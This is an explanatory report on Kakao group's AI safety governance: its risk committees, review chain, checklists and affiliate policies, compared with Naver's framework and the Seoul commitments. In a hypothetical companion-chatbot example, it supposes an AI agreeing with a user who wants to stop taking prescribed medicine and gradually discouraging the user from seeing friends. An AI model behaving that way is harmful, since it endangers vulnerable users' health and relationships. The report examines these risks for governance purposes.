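A group of department heads supports the committee. They look for risks in their areas every week, rate them, decide who should handle them and report to the committee. The committee can take important matters to the board's ESG Committee, its Audit Committee or the full board.

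Kakao's two reports give different schedules for the committee. In December 2024, Kakao said the committee regularly met on the last Thursday of every month. In June 2025, it described weekly meetings, with a faster route for urgent matters. The committee may have changed its schedule between the two reports. Under the monthly schedule, a service that misses a meeting may have to wait four weeks, which would give its developers a strong incentive to get everything approved the first time.

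In Kakao ASI, the committee reviews the AI Safety unit's results and must agree with them. It also determines which issues top management must decide. Management and the chief executive then give final approval for a model's release.

The reports therefore describe slightly different procedures for services and models. The last approval they mention is the ERM Committee's for a public service and the chief executive's for a model. The two procedures may be easy to combine if Kakao releases a new model and a service built on it at the same time. It is less clear what happens when Kakao builds a service on a model it did not train, such as OpenAI's. Kakao could test the whole service, but it could not retrain the model if the rating were high. It would have to rely on other controls, ask OpenAI for changes or drop the service.

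The committee's usual way of rating risks may also be a poor fit for AI. According to Kakao, the support group considers the size of a potential loss, its effect on strategy and reputation, and how often such events happen. The committee then sets controls according to the possible loss of company value. These criteria mostly measure harm to Kakao. A chatbot that badly harmed 30 lonely people might cost Kakao very little unless the press found out. The AI Safety unit has its own ratings, but Kakao has not explained whether the committee uses them directly or converts them to its usual scale.

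### A companion chatbot, step by step

As an example of how the rules would work, suppose Kakao wanted to put a companion chatbot in KakaoTalk. It would remember users' worries, chat with them late at night and message them first if they had been quiet for a while.

At the design stage, the developers would begin with the questions on security and privacy. They would have to decide how long to keep users' confessions and whether teenagers could sign up. They would also have to consider the tenth principle, because a chatbot that writes first encourages people to come back. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'* says Kakao has since created a checklist for protecting young people, which might help the developers decide about teenagers.

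**Identification.** The developers would apply for a review and explain the chatbot to the AI Guardians. All four kinds of risk could come up:

- The chatbot could agree with a user who wants to stop taking prescribed medicine, which would be flawed output.
- After months of conversation, it could start to discourage someone from seeing friends, though no tester had ever seen it do so. Kakao would probably call this a loss of control.
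- An adult could use it to practise manipulating children, which would be deliberate abuse.
- A developer could switch on the late-night messages for every user, including 14-year-olds, without thinking about it. That would be carelessness.

**Assessment.** The AI Safety unit would run its benchmarks and automated attacks, which could show how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice or produced sexual content. They would be less useful for detecting dependence, which may develop over weeks even if every answer is harmless. To measure dependence, Kakao could run a trial with adult volunteers and check whether they slept less, saw friends less often or became distressed when they could not use the chatbot. Kakao's descriptions of the cycle mention no such test.

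**Response.** Suppose the unit rated the risk as high because the chatbot handled suicidal users badly. The developers could retrain it to suggest a crisis line and add a guardrail model to block the worst answers. If the new rating were medium, the chatbot would meet the condition for release. It is unclear whether Kakao gives one rating to the whole system or a separate one to each risk. With a single rating, good results on privacy and security might hide a serious problem with dependence.

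**Approval.** The AI Safety unit would give its final opinion to management. The developers would complete the core checklist, and the case would go to the ERM Committee. If the chatbot used a new Kakao model, management and the chief executive would also have to approve the model. Kakao has not said whether the chief executive could release it despite a high rating, or whether anyone would record objections.

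Kakao ASI also covers monitoring and updates after release, and the developers would have to complete the core checklist again before updating the chatbot. But problems can appear without an update. Thousands of users might become attached to the chatbot, or someone might find a new way around its controls. Kakao has not published what would trigger a new review, how quickly it would have to happen, or who could switch the chatbot off in the meantime.

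Kakao does not need to publish all of this. Detailed test questions, for example, would help people get around the controls. But it could publish the criteria for a high rating, the person responsible for switching off a service, and the number of releases it has delayed, since these would give attackers little help.

### How independent are the reviewers?

In 2024, the AI Safety unit belonged to Kanana X, the division in charge of Kakao's AI services. The people who reviewed a service and the people who built it therefore worked in the same division.

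One practical reason for this is that reviewers who work near developers hear about projects early, when the design is still easy to change. They also know how the systems work and can build guardrail models that fit them. A separate department might receive a finished product a week before launch and have little choice but to accept it.

But the arrangement also meant that if the unit's staff rated a service as high-risk shortly before its launch, they could delay a project their own division wanted to finish. That pressure might lead them, without falsifying anything, to test a little less aggressively or to give the developers the benefit of the doubt when a result fell between medium and high.

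According to Kakao, the unit's tasks also included helping to improve the company's public image on AI and working with ministries, journalists and civic groups. Good safety work can improve a company's image, but a team responsible for both has a reason to play down a serious flaw, especially outside the company.

The ERM Committee provides a partial check because it is outside Kanana X. It can ask questions and refuse approval. But it relies largely on the AI Safety unit for information about AI, so it may not notice a risk that the unit has missed or played down. The committee also answers to the chief executive, who is responsible for Kakao's AI business as well as its safety. A release doesn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

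The group's rules had a similar weakness. Lee Sang-ho, a leader at Kanana X, also chaired the Technology Ethics Subcommittee, which wrote the core checklist. The developers, the reviewers and the subcommittee's chair therefore all came from the same division.

It is unclear whether the AI Safety unit is still part of the AI division in late 2026. Kakao's June 2025 report called the unit a dedicated department and placed it below the ERM Committee in a chart of the review chain, without mentioning Kanana X. The chart shows who reviews the unit's findings, but not who appoints its head, sets its budget or decides on promotions, which probably matter more to its independence.

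In July 2026, Kakao set up a panel of outside experts to advise the subcommittee, now called the AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee. Edaily reported that Kim Myung-ju, director of the AI Safety Research Institute, is a member. The panel could improve the group's policies, but advising on policy is different from checking a particular product before release, and there is no sign that the panel can stop a release.

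### Naver's framework and the two Seoul pledges

Kakao's rival Naver published its own AI Safety Framework in June 2024, four months before Kakao ASI. It deals mainly with loss of control and misuse. Naver (2024) defines loss of control as AI severely disempowering the human species. This is far more extreme than what Kakao means by the term, which is unpredictable behaviour. The Naver framework's main example of misuse is the development of biochemical weapons.

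To watch for loss of control, Naver aims to test its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their performance has risen sixfold. The sixfold rise only triggers a test, and Naver does not treat it as the point at which a model becomes too dangerous. Naver says the amount of computing used to train a model can indicate its abilities, but this is an imperfect guide because better training methods can make a model more capable without more computing.

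Naver's rules on misuse depend on whether a system has a general or a special purpose, and whether its need for safeguards is low or high. Naver can deploy a general-purpose system with a low need, with monitoring, but holds back one with a high need until it has added safeguards. It limits a special-purpose system with a low need to authorised users, and does not deploy one with a high need. These rules are more explicit than Kakao's about when to stop, although Naver gives no figures for "low" and "high" either.

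A third set of rules came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are voluntary promises by 16 companies that build advanced AI, including Naver, Samsung, OpenAI and Google. Each company agreed to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to explain how it chose that point. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

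| | Kakao ASI | Naver's framework | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Everyday errors, unpredictable behaviour, abuse and carelessness | Loss of control and dangerous misuse | Severe risks from the most advanced models |
| When to test | Throughout the system's life | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training |
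| Capability threshold | None published | A trigger for testing, but no danger level | Companies must set thresholds for severe risk, which they can base on capabilities |
| When to stop | No release while the rating is high | No release without adequate safeguards, or no release at all | No development or deployment if the risk stays too high |
| Final decision | Management and the chief executive | The board or its risk management committee | Each company assigns responsibility |

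Kakao is not among the 16 companies. According to Kakao, it joined 13 others in a different promise at the same summit, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. That pledge does not commit Kakao to set thresholds for severe risks or to stop developing a model that exceeds them. Eight companies, including Naver and Samsung, signed both.

It is unclear whether Kakao declined to join the frontier commitments or nobody asked it to. The commitments cover only general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Kakao's models are much smaller, so signing might have changed little about how it develops them.

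A company like Kakao has good reason to use a different kind of framework. Its most likely failures are ordinary but affect many people, such as a wrong payment, a leaked conversation or a chatbot that gives a teenager bad advice. A small model can cause any of these, and a test for biochemical weapons would not detect them. The risk also depends on how Kakao uses the model. The same model could be harmless when summarising a restaurant's opening hours but dangerous when acting as someone's closest friend. Kakao ASI accounts for this by reviewing services as well as models and by treating carelessness as a source of risk.

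The argument has limits, though. Kakao can't monitor or recall downloaded copies of the models it has released. As for ChatGPT for Kakao, OpenAI has signed the frontier commitments and can test its model for extreme dangers, but Kakao still has to check what happens when it connects the model to shops and other services.

A framework for consumer services can also have firm limits. Kakao could decide, for example, that it will not release a companion chatbot that fails more than one in 10,000 self-harm tests, or that an assistant must never send money without showing the recipient's full name. Such limits would suit Kakao's products better than a threshold based on computing power. They would also make it harder for managers to call a risk "medium" because a launch date was close.

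## How is AI at the affiliates overseen?

The AI Safety unit reviews Kakao's own models and services, while affiliates have to review theirs. For example, KakaoBank has to review a fraud filter it builds, and Kakao Mobility has to review changes to how it assigns taxis. The group sets common rules through its Technology Ethics Subcommittee. Affiliates that belong to the subcommittee must complete a core checklist before they release or update an AI service, and their own chief executives must sign it. Kakao's account of this procedure includes no step at which the group can refuse a release.

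### From shared notes to common policy

Kakao set up its first group body for technology ethics, the Community Technology Ethics Committee, in July 2022. Its eight members were Kakao, KakaoBank, Kakao Pay, Kakao Mobility, Kakao Entertainment, Kakao Games, the cloud company Kakao Enterprise and the AI research company Kakao Brain. They told each other what they were doing, discussed trends and agreed on a general direction. In its 2024 technology ethics report, Kakao called the committee a "consensus" organisation, so a member that disagreed presumably didn't have to follow the others.

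In April 2024, Kakao replaced the committee with the Technology Ethics Subcommittee and placed it under the CA Council's ESG Committee. The subcommittee was to write common policies for its members, look for risks in advance and plan how the group would regulate itself. Kakao Healthcare and the fashion company Kakao Style joined, and DK Techin, an IT services company, replaced Kakao Brain, which had merged into it. These changes brought the membership to ten.

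Some press reports give the wrong date for this change. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'... Develops Youth Protection Checklist* (2025) and Digital Today (2025) date the subcommittee itself to July 2022. The two articles are worded so similarly that the mistake may come from Kakao's announcement. A year earlier, Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency* (2024) correctly described a reorganisation in April 2024. The wrong date makes the group's power to set common AI policies look almost two years older than it is.

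The ten companies were a small part of the group, but they included the bank, the payments company and the taxi company, so the rules covered many services that people use every day. Kakao Pay's securities and insurance subsidiaries were not on the list, and Kakao's report does not explain whether a member's subsidiaries have to follow the same rules.

The subcommittee works at two levels. The members' heads of technology ethics meet monthly to decide the group's direction on important matters. Staff who handle technology ethics day to day, all team leaders or above, meet separately each month to turn those decisions into practical steps and pass them on to their companies. A Group Technology Ethics Team supports both meetings, manages the common policies, and meets the chair's staff every week.

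Agreement still matters under the new arrangement. Kakao says the heads of technology ethics decide on a direction and "reach agreement". It has not said whether they vote, or what happens if, for example, KakaoBank says a proposed rule conflicts with its duties under banking law.

### How 63 questions became a checklist

The core checklist began as a much longer self-assessment tool. A task force of planners, developers and service staff turned Kakao's nine principles of 2023 into questions that a team could answer about its own work, then tested a draft inside Kakao and revised it after feedback from the staff who had used it. The finished tool, from November 2023, had 63 questions. They followed the development of an AI system from planning to operation, and each was linked to one or more of the principles.

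Kakao then reworked the tool so that every service in the group could use it. The subcommittee agreed on the new version in June 2024, and Kakao dates its introduction to September. The core checklist has four stages:

1. planning and design;
2. data collection and processing;
3. model development and implementation;
4. operation and monitoring.

Its questions cover seven matters from the longer tool that the subcommittee thought every team had to check. Kakao's report gives the number but does not list them. The second stage, on data, probably covers whether the data came from a lawful source and is being used ethically, judging by DK Techin's own project checklist. Under that checklist, a project that uses AI has to show that it has completed the data stage of the core checklist, while a project without AI has to document lawful sourcing and ethical use instead.

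Kakao had a good reason to shorten the tool. A team that has to answer 63 questions each time it updates a service will probably copy most of its answers from last time, but it may think harder about seven. However, the shorter form can miss a problem that one of the other questions would have caught, and outsiders cannot judge how serious that is without seeing the seven questions.

In November 2025, Kakao (2025) announced at a United Nations forum that it had since added human rights criteria to its core checklists and guidelines.

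### One form, from the developers to the file

Suppose Kakao Entertainment wants its music service Melon to guess listeners' moods from the songs they play and suggest others to match. The feature could be popular, but it would also collect clues about who is depressed or has just been through a break-up. Under the 2024 rules, the form would go through four steps:

1. **Completion.** The company's technical or AI leader would go through the four stages and record the results, with the head of technology ethics taking responsibility.
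2. **Legal review.** The company's lawyers would check the form. They might ask whether listeners had agreed to this use of their data.
3. **Signature.** Kakao Entertainment's chief executive would sign.
4. **Filing.** The company would send the form to the subcommittee, which would keep it.

The chief executive's signature is probably the most useful part. An executive who has signed a form about mood data cannot later claim that the engineers never mentioned it. The signature also gives the lawyers and the technical leader a reason to be careful, because they are asking their boss to take responsibility for their work.

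The chief executive's sign-off could also become a formality. The rule covers updates as well as new services, but Kakao's report does not define an update, and developers may change a recommendation system every week. If every small adjustment counted, the chief executive would soon be signing forms without reading them. Limiting the rule to large changes would let a team avoid the checklist by splitting a large change into small ones.

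### Can the subcommittee refuse a release?

Some of Kakao's wording suggests that it can. Kakao writes that affiliates must "pass" the checklist before a release, and that the subcommittee checks risks in advance and responds to them. Affiliates must also file the form before the release, so in principle someone at the group could read it in time to object.

But the detailed description of the procedure ends with the subcommittee storing the form. Kakao mentions no reply, waiting period or standard for passing. The only approval it describes is the chief executive's, which the affiliate must obtain before filing. Since the subcommittee meets once a month, an affiliate could file a form the day after a meeting and release the service weeks before the next one.

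The law supports the same conclusion, because each affiliate's board and chief executive decide what the affiliate releases. The subcommittee could veto a release only if the affiliate had agreed to give it that power, and Kakao has published no such agreement. The available evidence therefore suggests that the group requires each affiliate to carry out a check and keeps proof that it was done, while the affiliate decides whether the result is good enough.

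The stored forms can still be useful. If Melon's mood feature caused a scandal, the group could look up what Kakao Entertainment had known and who had signed. Staff could also compare forms from ten companies and notice that several had the same problem. And a head of technology ethics who meets colleagues from the nine other companies every month may not want to defend a careless form. These benefits depend on someone reading the forms, and Kakao's 2024 report does not mention anyone doing so.

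### Rules for staff who use AI tools

The core checklist covers the services that affiliates offer, but employees can also cause harm with outside AI tools. For example, pasting customers' complaints into an outside chatbot may expose personal data. The subcommittee therefore introduced a group policy in September 2024 on how staff use generative AI (tools that produce text, images or other content).

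The policy covers security, copyright, privacy and transparency. It gives precautions for different ways of using the tools and explains what employees must check before relying on the results. Kakao already had a policy for its own staff, dating from June 2023. It revised that one in October 2024 to define which tools the policy covers, what data staff may use for training and how they may make images and videos.

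Kakao Entertainment applies the group policy by requiring employees to get permission before they use an AI tool. They must state their purpose, the data they will enter, some examples of use and how long they need the tool. The company's AI ethics department reviews the application before it grants access. Kakao Entertainment chose this system itself, and it is much stricter than a guideline. The group has been less strict about its 2025 training video on technology ethics. Digital Today reported that Kakao had "encouraged" affiliates to use it.

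### KakaoBank's system

KakaoBank adopted its AI governance policy in September 2023, seven months before the subcommittee existed. The bank has five principles of its own, on human rights, diversity, personal data, responsibility and transparency, and safety. It also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate means that an outside auditor examined how the bank manages its AI, but does not establish that any particular model is safe or fair.

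A chief AI governance officer oversees AI at the bank. Under this officer, a team from IT internal audit writes the criteria for rating risk, rates the models and checks the developers' work. Other departments help with consumer protection and information security.

A model that flags suspicious loan applications, for instance, would go through the following steps:

1. The developers enter the model in a register, and the governance team decides whether the policy applies to it.
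2. The developers describe the model in a form and may have to answer questions in an interview. The governance team then rates its risk as high, medium or low.
3. The developers compare their work with a checklist that covers the model's whole life. The governance team reviews their answers and can ask them to fix weaknesses.
4. If the risk is high, the chief AI governance officer must approve the model before the bank can use it.
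5. Once the model is running, its developers measure its performance at regular intervals, such as every month or quarter, and report the results.

The checklist is compulsory for medium-risk and high-risk models. Developers of low-risk models can decide whether to follow it. The bank says it makes this distinction to encourage its staff to use AI. A tool that sorts internal documents needs less scrutiny than one that can block someone's loan.

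A low rating removes most of the controls, so the bank's criteria for that rating matter, but Kakao's report does not give them. A fraud filter could look low-risk to someone who thinks mainly about the bank's losses, even though it could leave a customer unable to pay rent by freezing their account.

The bank's system has two advantages over Kakao's own arrangement in 2024. The people who rate a model do not work for the team that built it, whereas Kakao's AI Safety unit was part of the AI division. The bank also names a specific executive who must approve a high-risk model. One weakness is that the governance team, which is part of internal audit, writes the criteria, applies them and reviews the developers' answers. If auditors from that team later examined the system, they would be judging their own work.

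It is unclear how the bank's rules fit with the group's. The group's core checklist has no risk tiers. If the bank released a simple feature that sorted customers' questions by subject, its developers might be able to skip the bank's checklist but still need the chief executive's signature on the group's. A high-risk service would need the governance officer's approval under the bank's rules and the chief executive's under the group's. The KakaoBank chapter of Kakao's report does not mention the core checklist.

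### The other affiliates

Kakao Entertainment follows the group's approach most closely. Its AI ethics department introduces group policies to the company and writes procedures for applying them. A person in each service consults the department from the design stage. In September 2024, the company added the core checklist to its electronic approval system. Teams must go through the checklist during planning, when changes are easier to make, whereas the group's deadline is the release.

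Kakao Enterprise widened its technology ethics committee in October 2024 to include its cloud, AI and search businesses. The committee checks new AI features under group policy, including how they handle users' data. Some of the company's services use OpenAI's technology, so it amended its privacy policy to tell users that OpenAI processes personal data on its behalf.

DK Techin uses only the data stage of the core checklist. Its own list has six items, covering issues such as discrimination, accessibility and outside tampering. Five of the six come at the end of a project, when the team has the least time to fix problems.

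Kakao Pay introduced its own checklist for AI services in February 2024, before the group had one, and added questions about consent and the use of personal data in September. Four months later, the privacy regulator fined the company for sending data to Alipay without consent. Kakao Pay also monitors the files that contain its algorithms for comparing loans, savings accounts and insurance. If someone changes one of these files, staff receive an alert even if the developers do not report the change, and both the department responsible and a separate inspection department investigate why it was made. Kakao says the checks also cover whether a change was appropriate, but has not described the standard it uses. An authorised change could still harm borrowers, for example by moving the lenders that pay Kakao Pay the most to the top of the list.

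Kakao Games had a technology ethics committee from 2023. It defined eight kinds of risk and gave examples from its own business, such as the odds of winning random prizes, the order of items in a game's shop, spending limits and excessive play. Staff who could not judge whether data was biased could ask outside experts.

At Kakao Mobility, a technology ethics committee advises the executives and passes guidance to the developers. The company adopted the group's AI principles and Kakao's older algorithm charter, and added a short policy that puts the benefit and safety of "consumers and stakeholders" first. The policy doesn't cover what to do when the interests of passengers, who are consumers, conflict with those of drivers, who are stakeholders, which was the issue in the dispatch dispute. In 2024, Kakao Mobility began giving expected arrival time more weight in the first offer of a ride.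 Kakao attributes the change to repeated requests from taxi companies' associations and doesn't mention the subcommittee.

Eight affiliates have their own chapters in Kakao's report, but only Kakao Entertainment, Kakao Enterprise and DK Techin mention the group's checklist. The others may have completed it anyway, as the rules required. But KakaoBank and Kakao Pay, which have the best-developed systems, built them before the checklist existed and describe their own forms instead.

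### Control tower or advisory body?

Kakao describes the subcommittee as a "control tower" for technology ethics. In the same report, Lee Eo-hyeong, Kakao Enterprise's chief technology officer, calls it an "independent advisory body" within the CA Council. The first label suggests that affiliates must follow the subcommittee's instructions, while the second suggests that they can ignore its advice.

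"Control tower" fits how the group makes policy. The subcommittee wrote one checklist and one policy on generative AI for all ten members, which its predecessor had not done. Lee's term "advisory" fits better for decisions about particular services. KakaoBank uses "control tower" for its own governance team, which rates models and can send work back to the developers.

| Function | Who performs it |
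|---|---|
| Writing common principles and policies | The subcommittee |
| Adapting them to a business | The affiliate |
| Completing the core checklist | The affiliate |
| Testing a service and rating its risks | The affiliate, by its own methods |
| Approving a release | The affiliate's chief executive |
| Keeping the completed forms | The subcommittee |
| Withdrawing a harmful service | The affiliate, as far as Kakao has explained |

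Much of this division makes sense because the affiliates can draw on expertise that a central team could not easily replace. Kakao Healthcare has doctors and patients' groups check its health chatbot's answers, the bank knows lending, and the games company knows random prizes. In the report's foreword, Lee Sang-ho, then the subcommittee's chair, described the approach as "separately, yet together", with the subcommittee designing the framework and the affiliates working out the details.

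Nobody outside the affiliate has to agree that a service is safe, which is a weakness. Inside the affiliates, technical managers often run the checks. The chief technology officers of Kakao Pay and Kakao Enterprise chair their companies' technology ethics committees, so the executives responsible for building AI also lead the discussion of its risks. A second opinion from the group would be most valuable in those companies.

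Lee Eo-hyeong's word "independent" is harder to defend. The subcommittee was independent of each affiliate's management, but its chair, Lee Sang-ho, came from Kanana X. The chair could explain to other companies what had gone wrong in Kakao's own projects. But if an affiliate wanted to build a service on a Kanana model, the chair's division would be its supplier, and a warning about the model would be awkward for both the division and the affiliate.

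### New rules and fewer affiliates in 2026

The subcommittee continued after the ESG Committee it belonged to ended, and by October 2026 it had a new chair, Kim Se-woong. In *사람 대신 일하는 AI, 통제는 어떻게…카카오, 윤리 원칙 마련*, 최 (2026) identifies Kim as a Kakao vice president, but this does not establish whether the chair still comes from the people who build Kakao's AI.

Group AI policy has become less separate from the parent company. Ha Jin-hwa worked on the 2024 report while on the CA Council's staff. In October 2026, she presented the group's new rules at Kakao's developer conference as a senior manager in AI safety at Kakao, according to *카카오 "AI 윤리, 선언만으론 부족"…서비스 전 과정 위험 관리* (박, 2026). This change could help the affiliates, because the AI Safety unit has experience testing models, whereas the old subcommittee mainly handled paperwork. But Kakao's needs could also shape the rules more than the affiliates'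 needs do.

At least one of the ten companies has left Kakao's control. Digital Today reported in March 2026 that an investment vehicle of LY Corporation, the Japanese company behind the messaging app Line, was becoming the largest shareholder in Kakao Games, with Kakao remaining the second-largest. 변 (2026) described Kakao Games as sold in *카카오, 계열사 147개→92개…다이어트 끝내고 AI 성장 모드 돌입*, and expected the number of Kakao affiliates to fall from 92 to 86 once the official count excluded the games business. Kakao Games can keep its eight risk categories and its committee, since it created both itself, but Kakao has lost most of its means of persuading the company to keep filing forms.

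The new rules respond to the spread of AI agents. Ha pointed out that each answer from an agent can look normal while the actions together cause harm. Kakao therefore sorts the risks of agents into five areas, which might apply as follows to an agent that books taxis:

- **Control:** whether the passenger can stop a booking halfway through.
- **Goals:** whether the agent looks for the fastest ride, the cheapest one or the one that earns Kakao Mobility the most.
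- **Permissions:** how much it may spend without asking.
- **Resources:** which calendars, messages and websites it may read.
- **Interactions:** how it deals with other software, including another company's agent.

Kakao links these areas to safeguards such as human supervision, emergency controls and limits on data access. It wants teams to decide at the design stage what data and permissions each action needs and where a person must supervise. Testers can then check the finished service against those decisions.

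Kakao also announced six principles called SPIRIT: safety, privacy, inclusion, responsibility, user agency, and transparency and reliability. A companion guide, NORMA, explains how to apply them. Both draw on the ethics principles that the South Korean government adopted on 21 August 2026. According to *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), a post on the developer forum PyTorchKR, the government's principles are not legally binding but are meant to be the basis for more detailed standards in each field. It is unclear whether SPIRIT replaces the ten principles in Kakao ASI or applies alongside them.

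The subcommittee's seven outside advisers compared the new rules with Korean and international standards, while Kakao's safety, privacy, security and service departments checked whether staff could apply them. The outside participants included a philosopher, a UNICEF official and Byeon Sun-yong, who had helped write the principle on user autonomy.

A new checklist is due to take effect by the end of 2026. Teams will first describe the service, then screen it for risks, then check the controls and reach a verdict. This order should let teams answer fewer questions about a simple service than about an agent that can spend money, much as KakaoBank already varies its requirements by risk. Kakao will add questions about children to those in its existing youth checklist.

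박 also reported that Kakao records whether companies have carried out the required steps and shares the records with outside bodies. In 2024, Kakao had described only storing them. 박 does not name the bodies or specify what details they receive. If they receive only a list of completed forms, they would learn little about whether the services were safe.

The published descriptions also do not specify who will decide whether an affiliate's service is ready. If the affiliate's own staff decide, the decision will remain with the affiliate, as in 2024. If the subcommittee or Kakao's AI Safety staff decide, the group will have a say for the first time.

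## Does AI risk reach the compliance committee and the board?

AI risk reaches Kakao's board mostly as part of a yearly summary. No published document shows Kakao or an affiliate sending an AI safety review to the Compliance and Trust Committee, the outside body that monitors legal compliance in the group. Within the group's own system, this committee and the boards' outside directors are the only people outside management who could challenge a release.

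### A committee built on contracts

Kakao (2023) announced the committee on 3 November 2023, saying it was in a major management crisis and would accept control by an outside organisation. The chair, Kim So-young, was a Supreme Court justice from 2012 to 2018. Kakao gave the committee a broad remit, including excessive stock-market listings of affiliates, breaches of competition law, harm to users' interests and misconduct by top managers.

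Kim So-young chose the other six members, according to Kakao (2023). Five were outsiders: a professor of financial and corporate law, a business professor known for work on information systems, a former senior prosecutor, a former newspaper editor and a consultant who had co-founded an internet company. The sixth, Kim Jung-ho, was a Kakao executive. He missed the first meeting after publicly alleging corruption inside the company. By June 2026 Jung Jong-wook had joined, and the chair and the five outsiders were still serving. None of the original members was an AI specialist, although the information systems scholar came fairly close.

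The committee's authority over a company comes from an agreement approved by that company's board. Kakao, KakaoBank, Kakao Pay, Kakao Mobility and Kakao Games signed on 11 December 2023, and Kakao Entertainment joined after its board agreed. That left out four of the ten companies in the Technology Ethics Subcommittee, which sets the group's AI policies: Kakao Enterprise, Kakao Healthcare, Kakao Style and DK Techin. An employee worried about Kakao Healthcare's chatbot, for example, could not be sure that the committee had any power to investigate.

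At the companies that signed, the committee can demand an internal investigation or conduct its own. It can also call for the urgent suspension of important decision-making bodies. The Asia Business Daily's *Preliminary Review of Acquisition and Stock Transactions* lists the matters it reviews in advance:

- accounting and large share transactions;
- mergers, splits, acquisitions and stock-market listings;
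- transactions within the group.

The list does not include AI releases. But the committee can request data if a company may be breaking its compliance duties in a way that affects users or the rest of the industry. It can also send the company's board an opinion on violations by top executives. A biased ranking system or a chatbot that misuses personal data could fall under these powers, but someone would first have to tell the committee about the problem.

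The committee depends heavily on cooperation. Kakao's founder, Kim Beom-su, promised to respect its decisions and, as the largest shareholder, to hold subsidiaries responsible if they didn't follow them. Critics dismissed the committee as "showmanship" to get Kakao through its immediate troubles. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Chairperson Kim So-young*, the chair answered that the committee would build controls to help Kakao make the right choices whatever happened later.

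### Three recommendations, none about AI

In January 2024 the committee set up two subcommittees to prepare its agenda, one for compliance systems and one for trust and shared growth with business partners, but none for technology.

On 20 February it gave the six companies three months to produce plans for responsible management, ethical leadership and restoring public trust. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Compensation by Executives for Company Losses*, the companies had to set objective criteria for judging managers' performance and rules on when executives must pay for damage caused by illegal acts. They also had to write a code of conduct for executives, protect shareholders during mergers and listings, and set goals for working with small businesses.

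The committee recommended a systematic procedure for decisions "with significant social impact, such as large-scale investments". This could have covered AI, since releasing an AI assistant to almost everyone in South Korea could easily have such an impact. But Kakao also used large investments as its example when it presented its plans in June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Junshinwi Launches 6 Months Ago*. It promised risk assessments before such decisions and monitoring afterwards. It also promised closer checks on candidates for executive posts, a group code of ethics and an end to indiscriminate listings.

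The new procedures that followed also concerned investments. In November 2024 the group adopted rules that require lawyers to take part in investment discussions, The Asia Business Daily reported. The committee later introduced an investment checklist for companies to complete themselves. It resembles the core checklist for AI but covers different decisions.

The committee did intervene in one decision about technology managers when it told Kakao in March 2024 to deal with the reputational risk from a disputed choice of chief technology officer. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Kakao’s compliance committee more vocal in appointments* reported that Kakao promised to prepare alternatives, but also that the committee had been criticized as lax with affiliates. Kakao had supported another term for Kakao Mobility's chief executive even though the financial watchdog had recommended dismissal in the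 accounting dispute.

### What the annual reports cover

The committee's annual report for 2024 recorded 22 meetings and 97 agenda items since December 2023, according to Kakao (2025). It also covered investigations, meetings with staff and unions, and the three recommendations, which Kakao said it had finished implementing in January 2025. Kakao's summary does not mention AI, algorithms or the handling of users' data, but it also does not list the 97 items, so some may have concerned AI.

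The report for 2025, published in January 2026, describes the committee's first full evaluations of the companies' compliance systems. The committee gave each company its results and a list of weaknesses to fix. It also set standards for the diversity, independence and fairness of the ethics committee, and investigated reports of possible violations. Digital Today's (2026) summary of the report mentions AI only once, in connection with a meeting in November 2025. Shina Chung, Kakao's chief executive, told Kim So-young there that Kakao would seek growth by expanding its AI ecosystem. The summary records no discussion of the risks of this plan.

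The committee's workshop on 8 June 2026 was the clearest sign of a change. Ma Kyung-tae, a lawyer at Kim & Chang, Kakao Mobility's law firm in the dispatch case, lectured compliance officers on the AI Basic Act, South Korea's new general law on AI. The officers then discussed cases that could arise at their companies. *Kakao Compliance Committee Accelerates Efforts to Enhance Compliance Management* (Kim, 2026) describes AI governance as one of the main agenda items. Kim So-young promised to strengthen technology ethics.

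At the same workshop, the committee presented its latest evaluations. Digital Today lists three main areas: the involvement of boards and managers in compliance, the work of compliance departments, and progress on the group's compliance system. AI was not a separate area. The committee may add it next time, but neither the lecture nor the promise was a review of an AI system.

The descriptions of Kakao ASI also give the Compliance and Trust Committee no role in the decision-making chain. When Kakao (2025) announced its ESG report for 2024, it presented AI safety as a technology matter and the committee as part of responsible management. On the published evidence, AI reviews go only through the ERM Committee and the ESG bodies.

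### What the board receives

Kakao's board has an ESG Committee, which it created in January 2021, three years before the CA Council had one. Kim Beom-su was its first chair, according to Buaeri's *Kakao Preparing for Season 2*. Choi Se-jung, an outside director, later took over. The board's committee consists of Kakao directors and oversees Kakao's own managers, whereas the CA Council's former ESG Committee advised affiliates.

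When the ERM Committee reports to the board, it sends financial risks to the Audit Committee and non-financial risks, including AI, to the ESG Committee. A flaw in an AI service would therefore normally reach the ESG Committee, unless the ERM Committee thought all the directors should hear about it.

The ESG Committee met four times in 2024. According to Kakao, its agendas contained 11 items, and members were asked to approve only one, a purchase of renewable energy. The ERM Committee's work came up once, on 12 December, in a report on the year's risk management. The ERM Committee also gave the full board a report on its activities that year. It meets far more often than it reported to the directors, so they probably saw a short selection of what managers had discussed.

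At the December meeting, the ESG Committee also received training on Kakao ASI. Kakao had announced the initiative seven weeks earlier, and none of the ESG Committee's earlier agendas that year included it. The members may have heard about it informally, but the listed agendas suggest that they learned about a finished system and did not formally vote on its design.

The board had also paid little formal attention to AI risk the year before. Kakao's *Board*, a list of board decisions on the company's investor website, covers 18 meetings in 2023. The directors approved more capital for the AI company Kakao Brain, but no agenda item dealt with AI risk. In December they approved changes to the group agreement on shared growth and tighter controls on investments. These meetings predate Kakao ASI, and the directors could have discussed AI risk without making it a separate agenda item.

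### AI in Kakao's risk disclosures

Kakao includes AI among the risks it discloses. Its ESG report for 2024 lists AI under "technology ethics" and names biased or hateful AI as a long-term risk that could reduce users' trust, make services less competitive and seriously damage Kakao's reputation. The responses it lists include the subcommittee, the core checklist, Kakao ASI and a guardrail model called Kanana Safeguard. These entries show investors what Kakao has built, but don't give the number of high-risk ratings, delayed releases or serious incidents.

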